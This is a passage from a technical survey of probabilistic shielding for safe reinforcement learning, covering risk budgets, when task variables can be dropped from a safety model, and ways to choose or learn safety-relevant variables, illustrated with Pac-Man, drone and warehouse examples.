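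In the conference version, Jansen and colleagues drop the claim and warn that a sequence of bad choices may violate the specification with high probability. They consider judging each action on the assumption that the agent makes the worst possible decisions afterwards. This would give a real bound, but it could leave the agent with no allowed action, and it may be too restrictive even when some actions are still allowed.

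Hamel-De le Court, Belardinelli and Goodall (2025), in *Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, criticise the 2020 method for giving no formal guarantee about the policy and say that it may violate safety in practice. The corridor example and the conference paper's own warning support this criticism, although that paper's abstract still refers to adhering to safety constraints with high probability.

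Könighofer and colleagues, who include most of the δ-shield's inventors, object that methods that count earlier risks forbid actions because of dangers the agent has already survived. They add that such methods tend to be conservative and hard to compute. Judging each action without regard to past risks makes sense if the agent must always have a safe way forward from where it is now, but the shield has to account for those risks if at most 1 run in 100 may end in a crash.

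### Giving the agent a risk budget

Hamel-De le Court and colleagues keep count by adding a number q to each state, which works as a budget for the risk of ever reaching an unsafe state from there. The run starts with q equal to the overall limit p. Whenever the agent acts, it also chooses a budget α(s′) for each state s′ that could come next, subject to two conditions:

- The average of the new budgets, weighted by the probabilities of the next states, must not exceed q.
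- No budget may be smaller than β(s′), an upper bound on the lowest risk achievable from s′.

In the example with four moves and a limit of 10%, the agent begins with q = 0.1. If it takes the risky action, it reaches disaster with probability 0.1 and continues with probability 0.9. An unsafe state needs a budget of 1, so the first condition becomes 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × α ≤ 0.1, which forces α to be 0. The agent then has no budget left and has to choose the harmless action from then on.

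Hamel-De le Court and colleagues prove that every memoryless policy in this extended MDP, meaning one that depends only on the current state and budget, keeps the overall risk within p. Like the δ-shield, their method needs only the safety dynamics. They also prove that the best policy under the shield comes close to the best of all safe policies, and that the gap shrinks as β approaches the true minimum. However, learning is harder because the agent has to learn how to divide its budget as well as how to act.

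### Why no shield can be both safe and maximally permissive

Heck and colleagues proved that a shield can't keep every agent within a risk limit without interfering with some agent that already respects it. This holds for any limit strictly between 0 and 1, and an MDP with five states and no loops is enough to prove it. In the counterexample described earlier, the two states are equally likely and the limit is 50%. The shield has to block at least one of the two fatal actions, so it also blocks an agent that takes only that one, even though that agent respects the limit. For other limits, the proof adjusts the starting probabilities so that the whole run stays within the limit exactly when the part taken from the counterexample stays within 50%.

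The risk budget solves the problem by requiring the agent to provide more information. Before the next state is chosen at random, the agent must assign a budget to each of the two states, and the average can't exceed 0.5. It can assign 1 to the first state and 0 to the second, or the reverse, but not 1 to both. The budgets therefore give the shield information about what the agent may do in the state it never visits.

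Without such a commitment, a shield must assume something about the other branch. Heck and colleagues define an optimistic shield, which assumes that the agent would have acted as safely as possible there. It keeps a running total of the extra risk the agent has taken, weighting each choice by the probability of reaching it. In the counterexample, the fatal action in either state adds 0.5 × 1 = 0.5, which is just within the limit, so the shield allows both. An agent that takes the fatal action in both states always dies. A pessimistic shield assumes the worst about the other branch and blocks both fatal actions. It keeps every agent within the limit, but in the experiments it was about as restrictive as a worst-case shield.

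The δ-shield doesn't guarantee even the weaker form of safety that the optimistic shield provides, which requires only that some safe policy could have made the same choices along the current run. Heck and colleagues proved that for every δ and every limit strictly between 0 and 1, there is an MDP in which the δ-shield violates this requirement, so tuning δ can't guarantee it in general.

A third option is to decide in advance which risks to accept. In the counterexample, the shield could always allow the fatal action in the first state and never in the second. Heck and colleagues call a safe shield saturated if it can't allow any more policies without becoming unsafe. They approximate such shields from recorded behaviour. They add one choice at a time and keep it only if the worst agent the shield would then allow stays within the limit.

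They compared one of these shields with a variant of the δ-shield that limits the difference, rather than the ratio, between an action's risk and the lowest available risk. In a drone delivery task with a limit of 20%, an agent trained without regard for safety crashed in 24% of runs under the δ-shield variant, which blocked none of its actions. The constructed shield reduced the agent's risk to 20% and allowed 66% of its actions, while a worst-case shield allowed 21%. In a power management task with a limit of 1%, the δ-shield variant left the risk at 48%, the same as without a shield, while the constructed shield reduced it to 1% and allowed 79% of the actions.

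These constructions assume that the designer knows the whole MDP. Heck and colleagues leave for future work the case where only the safety-relevant quotient is available. They note that this case will require careful treatment of how the guarantees carry over from the quotient to the full model.

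## When can task dynamics be left out without losing the safety guarantee?

A designer computes a shield on the safety model, but the agent acts in the full environment, where it also sees the remaining dots and uses them to choose where to go. Heck and colleagues left open how guarantees carry over from the safety model to the full environment. For shields with a risk budget, Hamel-De le Court and colleagues answered this in their 2026 paper on robust shielding by proving that a condition on the observation map is sufficient for the guarantee to carry over.

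### The condition

Write φ for the observation map, so that φ(s) is what the shield receives when the full state is s. The map merges two full states s and t if φ(s) = φ(t). The shield can do without the rest of the state if any two merged states s and t agree in three respects:

- They have the same label, L(s) = L(t). The label lists the facts that the safety property refers to, such as whether the ghost has caught Pac-Man.
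- They have the same available actions, A(s) = A(t).
- For every action a and every merged state z, they have the same probability of moving into z. In symbols, Σ P(s, a, s′) = Σ P(t, a, s′), where both sums run over the full states s′ with φ(s′) = z.

The two states may lead to different full states, as long as they have the same total probability of moving to each merged state. The condition doesn't involve reward.

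If the condition holds, the designer can define the quotient model by giving each merged state z the label, actions and transition probabilities of any full state that φ sends to z. P̄(z, a, z′) denotes the resulting probabilities. If the condition fails, the results can depend on which full state the designer picks, so there is no single correct value to put in the model.

The idea is much older than shields. Mathematicians call a Markov chain (an MDP without actions or rewards) lumpable if its states can be grouped so that the totals match in this way. Computer scientists call a relation between states with all three properties a probabilistic bisimulation. Researchers who use bisimulation to simplify a planning problem usually also require merged states to have equal rewards, so they can find the best policy on the smaller model. A shield's model doesn't need rewards, so it can merge far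 more states.

One consequence is that the minimal risk x(s, h) from the drone example is the same for all merged states. With no steps left, it depends only on the label. Suppose that it is the same for all merged states when h − 1 steps remain. Grouping the possible successors by merged state then gives

Σ P(s, a, s′) · x(s′, h − 1) = Σ P̄(z, a, z′) · x(z′, h − 1),

where z = φ(s), the left sum runs over full states and the right sum over merged states. The right side is the same for every s that φ sends to z, and so is its minimum over the actions. A shield with a fixed threshold and the δ-shield both use these risks and nothing else, so on an exact quotient they allow the same actions as they would on the full model.

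### Checking a maze with 50 coins

In a Pac-Man maze with 50 open cells, one ghost and a coin in every cell, the safety model needs Pac-Man's cell, the ghost's cell and whose turn it is, which makes 50 × 50 × 2 = 5,000 states. The full model also tracks which coins remain, which raises the number to 5,000 × 2⁵⁰ ≈ 5.6 × 10¹⁸.

A full state is a pair (m, c), where m is the two positions and the turn, and c is the set of remaining coins. The observation map drops the coins, so φ(m, c) = m. A state is unsafe if Pac-Man and the ghost are in the same cell, and the walls determine which moves are available. The labels and actions therefore depend only on m.

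The condition on the transition probabilities holds if the coins don't affect anyone's movement. In that case, the probability of going from (m, c) to (m′, c′) is P̄(m, a, m′) if c′ is what remains of c after Pac-Man eats any coin in his new cell, and 0 otherwise. For a given c, each m′ has exactly one possible c′, so the sum over all c′ is P̄(m, a, m′), which does not depend on c.

The coins can be left out of the model without losing the safety guarantee, even though Pac-Man's movements change them, provided they do not influence the positions.

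Small changes to the rules would break the condition. In the original arcade game, one ghost speeds up when few dots are left, so the transition probabilities depend on the dots. The game also has power pellets that make the ghosts harmless for a few seconds, so the same positions can be safe or unsafe. If clearing a room of coins opened a door, the available actions would also depend on the coins.

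A shield's model can leave out a variable that is very important for the task. In one test environment from Hamel-De le Court and colleagues, the agent controls a media player with a buffer of up to 20 packets. In each step, a packet leaves with probability 0.7. The agent chooses between a fast action, which adds a packet with probability 0.9, and a slow one, which adds a packet with probability 0.1. It loses one point when the buffer is empty. The fast action also raises a danger level with probability 0.8, and the slow action raises it with probability 0.4. The agent has to keep this level at 20 or below with probability at least 0.5. The chance that the danger level rises depends on the action but not on how full the buffer is. The shield therefore needs only the danger level and the time, which give 22 × 101 = 2,222 states, while the agent also needs to observe the buffer to know when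 the fast action is worth the risk.

### Why the agent may still follow the coins

An agent that collects coins will take different actions in the same state of the safety model, because the model leaves out the coins. With Pac-Man and the ghost in the same cells, the agent goes left in one game because the coins are on the left, and goes right in another. It may seem that a shield without access to the coins can't guarantee anything about such an agent.

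A shield can leave out task dynamics because its safety bound holds however the agent chooses among the allowed actions. This is true of a worst-case shield because every action it allows keeps the game inside the winning region.

With a risk budget, the same holds on average. Suppose Pac-Man is at a junction with a 5% budget. The left corridor has a 2% chance of immediate capture, and the right corridor has none. If he goes left and survives, his new budget α has to satisfy 0.02 × 1 + 0.98 × α ≤ 0.05, so it can be at most about 3.1%. If he goes right, he can keep the full 5%. In both cases the new budgets average no more than 5%, counting capture as 100%, so it doesn't matter which corridor has the coins.

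### How the proof works

By Theorem 1 of the 2026 paper, if φ meets the condition and the quotient is finite, a shield computed from the quotient always leaves the agent at least one choice. Any policy that obeys the shield then violates the property with probability at most p in the full environment. The policy may use the full state, the whole history and random choices, and the full model may have infinitely many states.

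The proof uses the bound β from the risk-budget method, now defined on merged states. β is 1 in every unsafe state. In every other state z, at least one action keeps the average of β over the next states at or below β(z). The initial state must satisfy β ≤ p. (For properties that need an automaton, z also includes the automaton's state. Merged states have equal labels, so the automaton moves the same way from each of them.) The argument then has four steps:

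1. The agent is never stuck. While its budget is at least β(z), it can take the action just mentioned and use the values of β as its new budgets. The shield never accepts a new budget below β, so the agent is in the same position at the next step.
2. The budget doesn't grow on average. The shield's rule limits the average of the new budgets under P̄. The real environment draws the next state from P, but the condition says that P and P̄ give each merged state the same probability. The limit therefore holds in the real environment too, whatever has happened so far and whichever coins are left.
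3. A violation can happen only with a budget of 1, because β is 1 in unsafe states. Stop every run at its first violation, or after n steps if there hasn't been one. The average budget at that moment is at least the probability of a violation within n steps.
4. That average can't exceed the initial budget p, so the probability of a violation within n steps is at most p. Since this is true for every n, it is also true for a run that never ends.

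The budget in step 2 is a supermartingale, a process whose expected next value is never above its current value. The standard example is a gambler's money in games that are fair or worse. The gambler can't raise its expected value by changing strategy or by choosing when to stop, and step 4 relies on the second fact.

Hamel-De le Court and colleagues (2025) proved the bound for a shield built from the complete MDP. They described the step to a quotient as straightforward and used a quotient in their experiments, but they did not write out the proof, which Theorem 1 supplies.

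### Over-approximation is enough for safety

The proof compares the model's probabilities with the real ones only in step 2, and they don't have to be equal there. If the model overestimates the danger, the average real budget is lower than the shield assumes, so the bound still holds.

To allow for this, Hamel-De le Court and colleagues work with robust MDPs. A robust MDP gives each state and action a set of possible distributions over the next state, and an opponent picks one of them at every step. The shield computes its averages for the worst distribution in the set. For a property of the form "never enter an unsafe state", the bound holds if every full state s with φ(s) = z meets these requirements:

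- If s is unsafe, the model marks z as unsafe.
- Every action that the model offers in z is really available in s.
- For each of those actions, the real distribution over merged successors is in the model's set.

A probabilistic over-approximation can merge states that behave differently, provided that its sets of transition probabilities are large enough to cover the behavior of every merged state. For example, a Pac-Man model that ignores power pellets and treats every meeting with a ghost as fatal is still safe to use. It is not safe to use a model that assumes a locked door is open, because the shield may allow an action that leaves the agent with no escape except through that door.

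The paper's Theorem 3 covers the case where φ meets the exact condition but the designer knows the quotient's probabilities only to within some range, for instance because they come from samples. The proof constructs an artificial full model in which the opponent chooses the probability of each merged state from the given range. That probability is then divided among the corresponding full states in the same proportions as in the real environment. The quotient of this artificial model is the designer's robust MDP, so Theorem 1 applies to it. The real environment is the case where the opponent always picks the true probabilities, so it has the same guarantee.

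The water tank's shield is at the far end of this scale. Its set for each action contains every distribution over changes in water level that the designer couldn't rule out, and its risk limit is 0. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues remark that with a limit of 0, their shield is almost the same as the one Alshiekh and colleagues introduced.

### Leaving a variable free, freezing it or averaging it

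A designer can drop a variable from a model in several ways, which are easy to confuse because they all leave the same states. For example, suppose the ghost steps towards Pac-Man with probability 0.4 while the maze is full of coins and 0.6 once few are left. If the safety model leaves out the coins, the designer still has to decide what probability to use for this step.

| Treatment of the coins | Probability of a step towards Pac-Man | Does the guarantee survive? |
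|---|---|---|
| Left free | 0.4 or 0.6, whichever is worse at that step | Yes |
| Frozen at a full maze | 0.4 | No |
| Averaged over recorded games | About 0.5, if both cases were equally common | No |

If the model leaves the number of coins unconstrained, it allows everything that could happen for any number of coins. This makes it an over-approximation, so the theorem applies.

A frozen model describes the start of the game correctly but understates the danger later. Freezing is sound only if the chosen value is the worst one in every state. In this example 0.6 might meet that condition, but often no value does. If the ghost preferred left turns when there were many coins and right turns when there were few, a model frozen at either preference would understate the danger at some junctions.

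The average probability, 0.5, matches the recordings, but step 2 of the proof has to hold in every full state, including those in which few coins are left and the real probability is 0.6. The errors may not cancel out over a whole game either. The agent sees the coins and the shield doesn't, so the agent may take most of its risks late in the game, when the last coins happen to lie near the ghost. Pac-Man also behaved differently in the recorded games, so their average may not fit the new agent.

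The ghost models of Jansen and colleagues average over everything except the ghost's position and Pac-Man's zone. If nothing else affects the ghost's moves, the counts estimate the true quotient. If something else does, more data makes the estimate of the average more precise but doesn't make the model sound.

Leaving a variable free makes the shield somewhat less permissive. The opponent in a robust MDP chooses anew at every step, so it can treat the maze as nearly empty, then full, then nearly empty again. The shield has to guard against such sequences even though real coins never come back. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues note that finding the best policy is NP-hard in general if the choices in different states depend on each other, whereas independent choices allow efficient computation. A less computationally demanding improvement would be to add one bit to the model for whether few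 coins are left, and leave free only the moment when it changes. The maze would then have 10,000 safety states instead of 5,000.

### What the omission costs in reward

An over-approximation can cost reward because it makes the shield stricter, but even an exact quotient has a price.

For example, a drone might have a 50% chance of receiving an urgent parcel each morning. It can then take a shortcut, which has a 10% risk of a crash, or a detour, which has no risk. It earns 1 point for carrying an urgent parcel through the shortcut and nothing otherwise. The limit on the crash risk is 5%. The parcel doesn't affect the drone's flight, so the safety model may leave it out.

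The best safe policy is to take the shortcut only with an urgent parcel. Its risk is 0.5 × 0.1 = 5%, exactly the limit, and it earns 0.5 points on average. But the shield doesn't allow this policy. The agent must choose its next budget before it knows whether there will be a parcel, and the two kinds of morning are the same state in the safety model, so they get the same budget of 5%. With that budget, the agent may take the shortcut with probability at most one half, so it uses the shortcut for only half of its urgent parcels. It earns 0.25 points on average, and its real risk is 2.5%.

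This strictness is justified because the shield is built from the quotient alone, and the quotient would be exactly the same if urgent parcels arrived every morning. In that case, the policy would crash 10% of the time. If the safety model included the parcel, the agent could assign a budget of 10% to mornings with an urgent parcel and 0% to the others, and it would earn the full 0.5 points.

Theorem 2 therefore needs an additional assumption, which Hamel-De le Court and colleagues call conditional determinism. The sequence of merged states and actions so far must determine the full history. The urgent parcel example doesn't satisfy this assumption, because the same flight record can occur with or without a parcel. The coins in Pac-Man satisfy it if the game always starts with the same layout, because the record of Pac-Man's positions shows which coins he has eaten. The media player example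 doesn't satisfy it, because packets arrive and leave at random and the number in the buffer can't be determined from the danger level. The media player's shield is still safe, but Theorem 2 gives no bound on how much reward is lost by using it.

Under this assumption, and if β is below p in the initial state, Theorem 2 bounds the loss. Let d be the largest amount by which β exceeds the true minimal risk in any state, let β₀ be its value in the initial state, and define

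ε = d / (d + p − β₀).

If the total reward of a run always lies between −B and B, the best policy under the shield earns at most 2Bε less than the best safe policy. A similar bound holds when later rewards count for less. If β is exact, d is 0 and no reward is lost.

The proof takes any safe policy and turns it into one that the shield accepts. At each step the agent uses the policy's own remaining risk as its next budget, plus d to make sure that the budget isn't below β. Conditional determinism is what makes this possible. Each merged successor corresponds to a single full state, so the agent can work out in advance how much risk the policy would still run from there. The extra d would take the initial budget from p to p + d. To compensate, the agent follows the policy with probability 1 − ε and otherwise plays as safely as it can for the whole run. The value of ε is the one for which the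 average comes out at exactly p:

(1 − ε)(p + d) + ε · β₀ = p.

For a maze with 28 coins, a limit of 5%, β₀ = 1% and d = 0.1%, ε is 0.001/0.041, or about 0.024, and the loss is at most 2 × 28 × 0.024, or about 1.4 coins. If the limit were only 0.1 percentage points above β₀, ε would be 0.5 and the bound would be 28 coins, which is uninformative because the maze has only 28. The bound is useful only if the required level of safety is somewhat below the best achievable one.

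A risk limit of 0 avoids the problem with hidden variables because there is no risk budget to divide. A policy with no risk takes only actions after which the minimal risk is still 0. An exact quotient is enough to identify those actions, so a shield built from it with an exact β allows every policy that has no risk. In the drone example, a limit of 0 would rule out the shortcut every morning, whether or not the model includes the parcel.

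The loss can be larger if the agent itself has to work with merged states. *AlwaysSafe* (Simão, Jansen and Spaan, 2021) studies a related problem in which the limit applies to the expected total cost of a run. Its abstraction preserves this expected cost, so a policy that is safe on the abstract states is also safe in the full environment. But such a policy may be suboptimal because it can't react to anything the abstraction drops. A policy on the full states can be optimal but has no safety guarantee. A shield with a risk budget avoids much of this conflict because it uses the merged states only to restrict the agent, which still sees the full state.

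### Pac-Man without the coins

Hamel-De le Court and colleagues tested their 2025 method on a 15×19 Pac-Man map with one ghost and a coin in every position. Each coin was worth 1 point, a game lasted up to 1,000 steps, and the probability of capture had to stay at or below 1%. The safety model left out the coins and kept the positions and directions of Pac-Man and the ghost, but it still had more than 100,000 states.

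The experiments used interval iteration to compute β. This algorithm computes upper and lower bounds that converge to the minimal risk. Value iteration, the usual method, approaches the minimal risk only from below, so it doesn't give the upper bound required for the safety proof. The agent then trained for 500,000 steps with PPO, a widely used reinforcement learning algorithm. The comparison included PPO without a shield, as well as PPO-Lagrangian and CPO, which learn to respect a safety limit during training.

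In Pac-Man and the five other test environments, the shielded agent stayed within its risk limit during and after training, and it clearly outperformed PPO-Lagrangian and CPO. It learned slightly more slowly than unshielded PPO in most environments, and much more slowly in two grids where the direct route to the goal was too dangerous. The safety result was to be expected, because the designers knew the exact safety dynamics and the coins affected only the reward. The experiment is better evidence that the computation is feasible at this size.

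The 2026 paper used a smaller 7×10 map for its own Pac-Man tests. Its ghost heads towards Pac-Man with probability 0.4 and otherwise picks another direction at random, so its movement doesn't depend on the coins. The savings in these examples vary a great deal:

| Task | Left out | Safety model | Full model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50-cell maze, worked example | 50 coins | 5,000 states | 5.6 × 10¹⁸ states |
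| Pac-Man, 15×19 map (2025) | A coin in every position | Over 100,000 states | Not reported |
| Pac-Man, 7×10 map (2026) | Coins in up to 28 cells | 4,624 states | Up to 1.2 × 10¹² states |
| Media player (2026) | Buffer level | 2,222 states | 44,440 states |

Leaving out the coins doesn't reduce the number of moving objects, each of which multiplies the number of states in the safety model. The 2025 map has 100,000 states for two characters, or about 316 combinations of position and direction for each. Adding a second ghost would increase the total to more than 30 million.

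## How is it decided which variables affect safety?

A designer can use the condition on the observation map to check a proposed set of safety variables, but must first find one. In most work on shields, an expert chooses the variables. More automatic methods exist, but each relies on something a person supplied, such as a list of dependencies, a simulator or a set of labels.

### Starting from the safety property

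An expert usually decides by looking at which variables the safety property mentions and asking what can change them. Brorholt, Høeg-Petersen and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Shield Synthesis via State-Space Transformation*, do this for a standard control problem, a cart with a pole hinged to its top. The agent pushes the cart left or right fifty times a second, and the pole must stay within about 12 degrees of upright. The full state is the pole's angle θ and angular velocity ω, and the cart's position x and velocity v. The safety property concerns only the pole, so they build the shield from θ and ω and let the agent learn to keep the cart near its starting point.

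The equations of motion justify this choice. The angle θ changes at the rate ω, and ω changes at a rate that depends on θ, ω and the push, but not on x or v. The property alone isn't enough to justify the choice, because moving the cart swings the pole. If the model included friction between the cart and the track, the direction of the cart's movement would affect the pole, and the shield would need v as well.

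Experts are most likely to miss indirect influences like this one. Another is the effect of cold on the drone's motors, because temperature appears neither in the rule "never hit a building" nor in a list of moves between cells.

### Following the dependencies

A more systematic method is to compute a dependency closure, which researchers in model checking call cone-of-influence reduction:

- Start with the variables in the safety property.
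- For each variable in the set, add every variable that its next value depends on.
- Repeat until a round adds nothing new.

If dep(v) is the set of variables that the next value of v depends on, each round computes

Cₖ₊₁ = Cₖ ∪ ⋃ dep(v),

where the union runs over all v in Cₖ. The starting set also has to include any variable that determines which actions are available.

When the procedure stops, the next values of the variables in the set depend only on their current values, the action and chance, so the set meets the condition for an exact quotient.

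A warehouse robot, for example, must never collide with a moving cart. The cart follows its own route, and a heavier load makes the robot slower to brake.

| Variable | Its next value depends on | When it joins the set |
|---|---|---|
| Robot's position | Position, speed | Start |
| Cart's position | Cart's position | Start |
| Robot's speed | Speed, load, action | Round 1 |
| Load | Load, robot's position, parcel locations, action | Round 2 |
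| Parcel locations | Parcel locations, robot's position, action | Round 3 |
| Battery | Battery, speed, load | Never |
| Score | Score, parcel locations | Never |

The set excludes the battery and the score because nothing in it depends on them, although both depend on variables in the set. Unfortunately, the set includes the parcels, which account for most of the task's size. With 100 cells for each vehicle, three speeds, and ten parcels that can each be on a shelf, on the robot or delivered, the safety model has 100 × 100 × 3 × 3¹⁰ states, or about 1.8 billion. The load adds no states because the parcels on board determine it. Without the parcels and the load, the model would have 30,000 states.

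The closure can include more variables than necessary because it records whether one variable depends on another, not how strongly. If the braking formula mentioned the load, the closure would include the load and all the parcels, even if only loads above 50 kg affected braking and the robot never carried more than 40 kg.

The procedure can also leave out variables that affect safety if the list of dependencies is incomplete. In the table, speed doesn't depend on the battery. If a weak battery reduces braking force, the table's entry for speed is wrong, and the procedure returns an unsound set without warning. It also can't add a variable that nobody wrote down, such as whether the floor is wet.

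Software can do some of this work when the model is already in a formal language. *Out of Control* (2020) describes a tool for PRISM, a widely used language for probabilistic models. The tool uses the property being checked to select variables and simplify the model before a model checker builds the full state space. *Optimizing Epistemic Model Checking using Conditional Independence* (2016) covers the related problem of checking what an agent can know from its observations. Its method drops observed variables that add no information about the variables in the formula, such as one that can be computed from other observed variables.

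### Cutting the set down again

In the warehouse model, the number of parcels affects the load, which affects speed. Engineers can shrink the model by removing one of these dependencies, and they have several ways to do this without losing the guarantee.

The simplest option is to drop both the load and the parcels from the model and allow for every braking distance that any load could produce. This reduces the model to 30,000 states. If an empty robot needs 1 metre to stop and a full one needs 3, the shield will keep even an empty robot at least 3 metres from the cart.

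If the robot can weigh its load, the model can instead include a variable for whether the load is light or heavy, which doubles the number of states to 60,000. The model leaves out the parcels and lets the load change whenever the robot is at a shelf. Between shelves, the shield can then use a shorter stopping distance when the load is light.

Engineers can also change the robot so that fewer variables affect safety. If a brake controller produces the same deceleration at every load, the load no longer affects speed, so the closure stops after adding speed. The guarantee then depends on the controller working as intended.

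All three cuts leave a model that allows everything the real robot can do. Replacing the load with its average would exclude some of that behavior, for the reasons given in the previous section. Engineers also leave out objects based on distance and time, such as a cart too far away to reach the robot within the shield's horizon.

### Writing rules over a few facts

Designers can avoid writing a transition model by stating directly what makes an action dangerous. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Logic Shields* (Yang, Marra and colleagues, 2023) does this with a probabilistic logic program, which consists of if-then rules and facts that each hold with some probability. In its driving example, a neural network uses sensor input to estimate the probability of an obstacle in front of the car (0.8), to its left (0.2) and to its right (0.5). Under one of the rules, accelerating with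 an obstacle in front leads to a crash with probability 0.9.

From the facts and rules, the program computes P(safe | s, a), the probability that action a is safe in state s. For accelerating, this is 1 − 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.28. If π(a | s) is the probability that the agent would choose a, the shield changes it to

π⁺(a | s) = P(safe | s, a) · π(a | s) / Σ P(safe | s, b) · π(b | s),

where the sum runs over all actions b. Suppose the agent would accelerate half the time and every other action is completely safe. The denominator is 0.5 × 0.28 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.64, so the probability of accelerating falls from 50% to 0.14/0.64, or about 22%.

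This shield makes dangerous actions rarer but removes an action only if its estimated safety is 0. Yang and colleagues prove that, as measured by the program, the new policy is at least as safe as the old one in every state. (The new policy's safety is the average of P(safe | s, a)² under π divided by the average of P(safe | s, a), and the average of a square is never less than the square of the average.) Because the formula is differentiable, they can also train the agent through the shield and penalize policies that the program rates as unsafe.

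Here, the designer chooses facts instead of state variables, and can still leave out something important. In one experiment, a car had to stay on a race track, but the shield's sensors did not capture the car's inertia, which depends on its speed and on friction. Yang and colleagues compared their method with a conventional shield that used the same sensors but either accepted or rejected each action. Even with perfect sensor readings, the conventional shield led to 18% more violations than no shield, while their method reduced violations by about half. They explain that when the sensors are insufficient, the agent has to be able to act slightly unsafely to learn. Their method allows this, but it doesn't supply the missing information about speed.

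The rules normally cover only the next step. They could approve of accelerating towards a green light, although the car would then be unable to stop if the light turned red. Ascari, Tamassia and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Option Shielding*, extend the method to options, which are multi-step actions such as "drive to the next intersection". They define the safety of an option o as the expected product of the safety of its steps:

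P(safe | s, o) = E[∏ P(safe | sₜ, aₜ)].

An option with five steps, each 95% safe, has a safety of 0.95⁵, or about 77%. Computing the expectation exactly would require a transition model, so Ascari and colleagues train a safety critic, a table or neural network that estimates the expectation from observed steps. They then reweight the agent's choice of options with these estimates, using the same formula as before.

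They tested this on a simulated 23×23 city map with three pedestrians. To imitate inertia, the agent had to repeat its previous move with probability 0.3 at each step. The rules referred only to the four neighbouring cells, but the critic could learn the effects of inertia from what happened after each move. There were 75% fewer violations than with the one-step shield when the critic learned alongside the agent, and 98% fewer when it had trained beforehand. The 75% figure is the better guide for an agent that starts without data, because training the critic beforehand required recorded steps.

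The critic learns only from the safety values that the rules produce. If the rules don't mention cyclists, it will never learn to avoid them, however many steps it observes.

### Generating the model from a simulator

A simulator already defines how its variables change, so software can translate that definition into a model for the shield. Pranger and Könighofer provide such a translator in MiniGridSafe, their extension of MiniGrid, a library of small grid environments for reinforcement learning. A single command generates the PRISM model, including walls, slippery tiles and slip probabilities.

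MiniGridSafe also needs no hand-written observation map, because the generated model matches the environment by construction. In other environments, a mistake in the map could make the shield look up the wrong state.

In MiniGridSafe, users describe other agents by lists of tasks, such as going to a certain cell or following the red agent. The translator automatically models these agents as worst-case opponents, as in the patrol experiment, so the shield doesn't depend on the task lists being right.

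This approach assumes that the simulator is accurate. If the real floor is more slippery than the simulated one, the generated model will also underestimate how slippery it is. The approach also needs a translator for each kind of simulator. Pranger and Könighofer plan to add translators for Isaac Lab, which simulates robots, and PettingZoo, a library of multi-agent environments. A larger simulator would contain many variables that don't affect safety, so a designer would still have to reduce the generated model, for instance by dependency closure.

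### Learning the transitions from experience

If there are no equations or simulator to translate into a model, the model can be learned from the agent's own experience. Tappler, Pranger and colleagues (2022) tested this in *Automata Learning meets Shielding* on 24 grids with pits and slippery tiles. They still chose the observation map by hand. It included the terrain of the agent's tile and the directions of any neighbouring pits, but not the agent's coordinates.

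Their procedure repeats three steps:

1. The agent trains for 1,000 episodes while the software records its actions and observations.
2. An algorithm arranges all the recorded sequences in a tree and merges branches whose continuations are statistically similar. The result is a small MDP.
3. The software computes a new shield from this MDP, looking two steps ahead, and the agent continues training with it.

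During training, the model treats actions the agent hasn't tried as harmless, because otherwise the shield would prevent exploration. For the final shield, Tappler and colleagues suggest treating untried actions as violations.

The shield's benefit depended on the grid's layout and size. In a medium-sized grid with pits beside the direct route, shielded agents started reaching the goal after about 7,000 episodes, and unshielded agents needed about twice as long. In the largest grid of another layout, where walls and pits blocked the shortest paths, shielded agents learned to reach the goal consistently after about 18,000 episodes, while unshielded agents still hadn't after 30,000. In a third layout, where the pits were further from the best routes, the shield made hardly any difference.

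In the three smallest grids with walls, the learned model had slightly more states than the grid had tiles, even though the observation map was supposed to simplify the environment. One reason is that tiles with the same observation can lead to different outcomes, and the algorithm then separates them by the sequence of earlier observations. This partly compensates for a map that leaves out too much information, but it takes more data and works only if the earlier observations differ.

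The method can't prevent all violations, since the agent has to fall into some pits before the model can include them. *Dynamic Shielding for Reinforcement Learning in Black-Box Environments* (2022) also describes learning an automaton alongside the agent, but it assumes that the same sequence of inputs always produces the same output. Slippery tiles, or any hidden variable that changes the outcome, would break this assumption.

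### Learning the variables as well

Neural networks can also learn which features to keep. *Do Androids Dream of Electric Fences?* (He, León and Belardinelli, 2021) bases its shield on a world model, a network that compresses observations into a list of numbers called a latent state and predicts how this state will change. The designer only has to label whether a violation occurred at each step. The network learns to predict these labels together with the observations and rewards.

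Before each action, the shield simulates 10 or 20 possible futures within the world model. If the share of futures that contain a predicted violation exceeds a threshold, it tries other actions until it finds one that appears safe. If it finds none, the agent acts at random. He and colleagues report these averages over five training runs:

| Task | Violations during training, without → with shield | Violations per test episode, without → with shield |
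|---|---|---|
| Fixed grid, seen as images | 2,306 → 1,262 | 2.25 → 0.30 |
| Randomly generated grids, seen as images | 15,309 → 14,018 | 33.7 → 4.50 |
| Car near a cliff, controls stick 10% of the time | 90 → 58 | 0 → 0 |
| Car near a cliff, controls stick 50% of the time | 158 → 92 | 0.54 → 0.18 |

The shield helped less during training than afterwards, partly because it can't work until the world model is reasonably accurate. An untrained network might label every state unsafe and stop the agent from exploring, so He and colleagues left the shield off at first. They also tested a shield that looked ahead in the real simulator instead of a learned model. This shield allowed no violations in either grid, which suggests that errors in the world model caused at least some of the violations in the table.

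Goodall and Belardinelli (2023), in *Approximate Model-Based Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, develop the idea further. They add safety critics that estimate the risk beyond the end of each simulated future, and they calculate how many futures the shield needs. To estimate the probability of a violation to within ε, with confidence 1 − δ, it needs at least

m = (2/ε²) · ln(2/δ)

simulated futures. For an error of 5 percentage points and 95% confidence, this is 2,952. With the true dynamics, a quarter of that number would be enough.

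The bound also requires the learned model's one-step predictions to be within ε/n of the real probabilities in every state, where n is the number of steps ahead. For 20 steps and the same ε, this is 0.0025. Goodall and Belardinelli acknowledge this is a strong assumption and suggest that the model may need such accuracy only in the safety-relevant part of the state space. A designer would still have to identify that part. In their experiments on Atari games, the method led to substantially fewer violations during training than other safety-aware algorithms, but it lacks the guarantees of a conventional shield.

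A latent state can't contain information that the observations never provided. *How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?* (2025) describes two problems this causes for robots with cameras. In an estimation gap, the robot can't tell whether it is violating the safety property now, for example because an ordinary colour image doesn't show temperature. In a prediction gap, the robot can recognise a violation once it happens but can't foresee it. For example, a camera shows a spill but may not show beforehand whether the bottle was full.

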